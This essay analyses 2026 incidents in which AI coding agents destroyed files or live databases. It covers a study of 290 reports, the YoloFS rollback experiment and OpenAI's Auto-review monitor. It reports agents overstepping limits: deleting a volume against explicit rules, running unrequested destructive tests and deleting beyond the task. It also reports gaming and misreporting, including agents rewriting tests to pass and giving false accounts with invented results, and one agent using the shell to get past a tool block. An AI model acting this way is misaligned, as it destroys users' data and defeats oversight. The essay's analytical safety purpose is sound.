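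OpenAI said the deletions were extremely rare but gave no rate, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. OpenAI first steered users towards safer permission settings. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that by late August, Codex checked the target of every deletion before carrying it out, and users could no longer switch on full access by accident. Neither change required a model that knew more about the dangers of deleting files. The check gives the agent the fact it was missing, and the change to full access limits what the agent can do without that fact.

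Written warnings can also create a danger. By August, the instructions that OpenAI supplied with its models prohibited commands such as `rm -rf $HOME`, and Codex copied these instructions into a data file. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a case on Windows in which the agent gave the shell (the program that runs typed commands) the path of such a file in place of a program. The shell then treated the data as commands, so a prohibited command quoted in the file could have run. Of all the cases here, this comes closest to an unfamiliar hazard, because people have written a lot about dangerous commands but little about warnings that a computer might execute.

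### Live data treated as disposable

Also in July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reconstructs the accident from the developer's post:

1. The agent used a tool called Prisma to look for differences between versions of the database's structure.
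2. To do this, Prisma needs a spare database, called a shadow database. It empties the shadow database and rebuilds it from the project's records of past changes.
3. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow.
4. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from records that were out of date. Two tables that the records didn't mention vanished completely.

The site lost its user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The agent noticed within minutes, stopped, and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups and other copies held most of the information, but the developer still had to rebuild the site.

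According to Antipov, the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one, which would make this a misread situation. But the agent may have known that the database was live and not realised that Prisma empties a shadow database. That would be a known-hazard mistake, because anyone can look up how Prisma works. In either case, a separate test database or an account with read-only access to the live one would have prevented the accident.

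Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a production database (one that a working service depends on) three days after Shumer lost the files. GPT-5.6 Sol had run what it called "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Such tests often wipe a database to start from a known state, which is sensible on a copy. The accident looks like a misread situation if Sol mistook the database for a copy, and like purposeful overreach if it recognized the production database.

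In September, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing old stock-option data. Most of the work went well, but the agent made a mistake while rebuilding a test environment that contained *junctions*, which are Windows folders that only point to another folder. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the junctions as real folders, followed them into the live project and deleted files there. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* gives the total as 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The accident also damaged the project's Git repository, so the developer couldn't recover the files' history.

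Deleting the contents of a test folder is a reasonable way to start rebuilding it, so this was another case of an agent misreading its situation. The agent could have listed the folders to find out that they were junctions. A copy of the repository on another machine would have saved the history, and other developers on Reddit criticised the lack of one. The only source for this account is a Reddit post that its author has since deleted.

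### A deletion the agent could explain

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, it gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a database volume, which wiped the company's database in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that PocketOS recovered its data two days later. In the meantime, rental companies had no access to their bookings or customer records.

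Jer Crane, the company's founder, asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that deleting a database volume was "the most destructive, irreversible action possible" and that it should have asked first. Its instructions ruled out destructive actions without permission. If we take the reply at face value, the agent understood the danger, knew the rule, and deleted the volume anyway because that seemed to solve its problem. This would be purposeful overreach. Premise 2 also requires knowledge from human data to guide action, and here it would clearly have failed to do so.

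I would be careful with such a confession, though, because a language model that has just learned it destroyed a database can write a convincing apology whatever it believed at the time. It might have thought the volume belonged to a test system, for example. The reply shows that the model could describe the danger when asked, so a lack of warnings in its training data can't have been the problem. A credential without permission to delete volumes would have prevented the loss whichever explanation is right.

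### Testing the pattern

In most of these cases, an agent took an ordinary step, such as clearing a temporary folder or resetting a test database, but was wrong about what it was clearing or resetting. Judging by the headlines, two further accidents fit this description. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the model mistook a home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo an error. The model apologised for a "typo", but the headline describes a false belief. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a clash between variables, which sounds much like the `$HOME` accidents.

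Other accidents look more like slips. In December 2025, Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` to delete three project folders (Willison, 2025). The last item, `~/`, is the user's home folder, which the task gave no reason to delete. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a script that should have removed temporary Python folders but erased a drive because of one misplaced backslash. These two accidents are the best candidates for random blunders, since one or two improbable characters could account for each. They are still far from random action, because the agent was carrying out a sensible plan and got one detail wrong.

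One similar-looking accident belongs with the known-hazard mistakes. Docker, a software company, describes how Claude Code created a folder named `~` and later tried to delete it with `rm -rf ~`, but the shell interpreted `~` as the user's home folder. The agent was right that the folder existed but wrong about how shells treat the symbol, which introductions to the subject explain.

Accidents in which the agent did more than it was asked to are harder to classify. Docker also reports that an investor, Nick Davidov, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise a desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted 15 years of family photographs. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a student describes asking Codex to remove unneeded files from one project. Codex started deleting files across the whole C: drive and had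 removed 700 gigabytes before the student noticed. We would need to see the commands these agents ran to know whether they misread a location or ignored a limit.

A report from a GPT-6 Sol user fits the pattern worst. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger complains that the agent also ran random scripts and that the episode cost more than $10,000. (Systemd starts and manages other programs on most Linux machines.) Rebooting a server takes one command. If the description is accurate, this case is the closest of these to the random actions of an untrained agent, although the agent's first command may have failed, leading it to try increasingly drastic ways to force a reboot.

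So the pattern holds for perhaps two thirds of the cases with a known mechanism, and most of the exceptions still involve a sensible plan. These cases roughly fit the argument from pretraining, since random blunders are scarce and misread situations are common. The argument also predicts few mistakes with known hazards, but those keep occurring. Unfamiliar hazards hardly appear, perhaps only because people mostly use agents on well-documented software.

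### What 290 reports have in common

My sample consists of cases that became famous, so I compare it with a larger one. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. About 70% came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and most of the rest from social media, forums and blogs. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the others described ways to attack an agent or weaknesses that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

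Across the incidents and demonstrated attacks, agents more often ruined files by writing to them (44%) than by deleting them (39%). The remaining 17% were leaks of secrets such as passwords. Press coverage gives a distorted picture of what usually goes wrong, because an overwritten source file is less newsworthy than an erased hard drive. Where the outcome was known, the user permanently lost some or all of the data in 40% of cases and could restore it easily in 31%.

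The model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports. Zhong and colleagues sorted its errors into six groups, and a report can appear in more than one:

| What the model did | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued the wrong goal | 76 | Deleted files when asked to archive them |
| Went beyond the task | 50 | Deleted all the project's code when asked to delete only its own files |
| Ignored instructions | 38 | Concentrated on the problem and skipped checking the rules |
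| Lost instructions when a long session was condensed | 28 | Stopped following a rule that was no longer in its context |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 27 | Wiped a drive because of wrong quotation marks |
| Obeyed an attacker's text | 21 | Leaked secrets after reading a web page |

We would expect random blunders to show up as incorrect tool use, which accounts for at most 16% of the reports in which the model was at fault. Some of the 27 incorrect tool use reports don't describe random blunders, including one about another agent that tried to delete a file named `~`. The figures therefore support the claim that few accidents come from chance.

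They give less support to my other claim, that false beliefs about local facts explain most of the rest. The largest group includes agents that changed a program's tests to make them pass, which looks much more like purposeful overreach than like misreading a folder. Others used the shell to read a file after a built-in tool had blocked access to it. I suspect that misread situations cause many of the worst deletions but a smaller share of accidents overall.

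A small mistake by an agent may be enough to cause an accident. In one case from an earlier draft of the study by Zhong and colleagues, an agent copied files from iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and then removed the originals. The copies were empty placeholders, so 110 legal documents were lost. A careful person would also copy files before removing the originals, but checking the size of one copy would have prevented the loss.

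Agents also often fail to notice the harm they have caused. In 68% of the reports that mention the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS to find out whether agents would behave better with more information. YoloFS holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see which files the command changed and return to an earlier snapshot if necessary. They tested it on 11 tasks that each had a step with a hidden destructive side effect. The agents detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them.

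The test had only eleven tasks, and its designers chose ones with exactly the problem they had set out to solve. The result still fits the deletions well. The agents had enough judgement to recognise damage when they saw it, but they hadn't been able to see what their commands did. More human data wouldn't fix that, because it can't tell an agent which files a script has just changed on somebody's laptop.

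Sandboxes give only limited protection against these accidents. In 58% of Zhong and colleagues' cases, the harm was inside the project the agent was working on. An agent has to be able to change those files to do its job, so a sandbox can't prevent it from ruining them without also blocking its work.

### Why these reports can't give a rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, reports 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and I would rely more on Zhong and colleagues' 158 confirmed incidents because they explain how they collected and sorted them. The totals can't be added together because some cases are probably in both.

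Neither total reveals how often agents cause accidents. To get a rate $r$ from $N$ reported accidents, we would also need the share $f$ of accidents that people report and the total number of actions $A$ that agents took:

$$r = \frac{N}{fA}.$$

If people report one accident in ten and agents took a trillion actions in the period, 158 reports imply about 1.6 accidents per billion actions. If people report one in a thousand and agents took only a billion actions, the same reports imply about 1.6 accidents per 10,000 actions. The second estimate is 100,000 times the first, and I don't know of any evidence that would rule out either reporting rate.

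The share of accidents that people report also changes over time. Shumer's post about the lost files drew 4.5 million views. After that, people who might otherwise have restored a backup and said nothing had a reason to speak up. A cluster of reports after a model's release can therefore result from a worse model, more users or more attention. Incident databases don't solve this problem, because they often draw on the same few articles. For instance, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of press coverage.

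OpenAI has published one set of figures that includes the total number of actions. In Codex's Auto-review mode, the agent works freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent has to approve anything that would reach outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use within OpenAI in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The agent took 9,280 of these actions inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

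The refusal rate of seven in 10,000, or 700 per million, isn't an accident rate. The reviewer may have refused harmless actions and approved harmful ones, and it didn't check what happened inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on how people use the agent. If one refused action in a hundred would have done real damage, the accident rate without the reviewer would be at least 7 per million.

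The snapshot does help explain why people switch their protections off. Without the reviewer, a user would have had to answer 720 requests to stop seven actions, about one in a hundred. Someone who has just approved 99 harmless requests is unlikely to read the next one closely. In Zhong and colleagues' earlier draft, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had approved actions automatically or without much thought.

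### What a small rate adds up to

A low rate adds up in ordinary use just as it does in a long training run. One harmful action in a million comes to 1,000 in a billion. For a single user, though, the same rate can seem like nothing for months. Someone whose agent takes 1,000 actions on each of 250 working days a year will see 250,000 actions. The chance of at least one harmful action in that year is

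$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{250000} \approx 22\%.$$

About four in five users would finish the year believing their agent was perfectly safe. The agents of a million users would take about 250,000 harmful actions a year.

How bad this is depends partly on how often people make the same mistakes. People also mistype paths and mistake live databases for test ones, and Notebookcheck says the misplaced backslash could have happened to anyone. A deletion command also runs just as fast when a person types it. But the incident collections don't record people's mistakes, so we can't use them to judge whether agents are more careful than the people they work for.

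An agent could match a careful person on each action and still have more accidents, because it takes more actions. Suppose both do harm once in a million actions. A person who takes 200 actions on each of 250 working days a year would have an accident every 20 years on average. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day on the same schedule would have one every four years, and a user with ten such agents would have about five every two years. The fairest comparison would be accidents per completed task, since the agents presumably get more done. It would also have to account for severity, because ten agents with full access can reach much that one person would never have touched.
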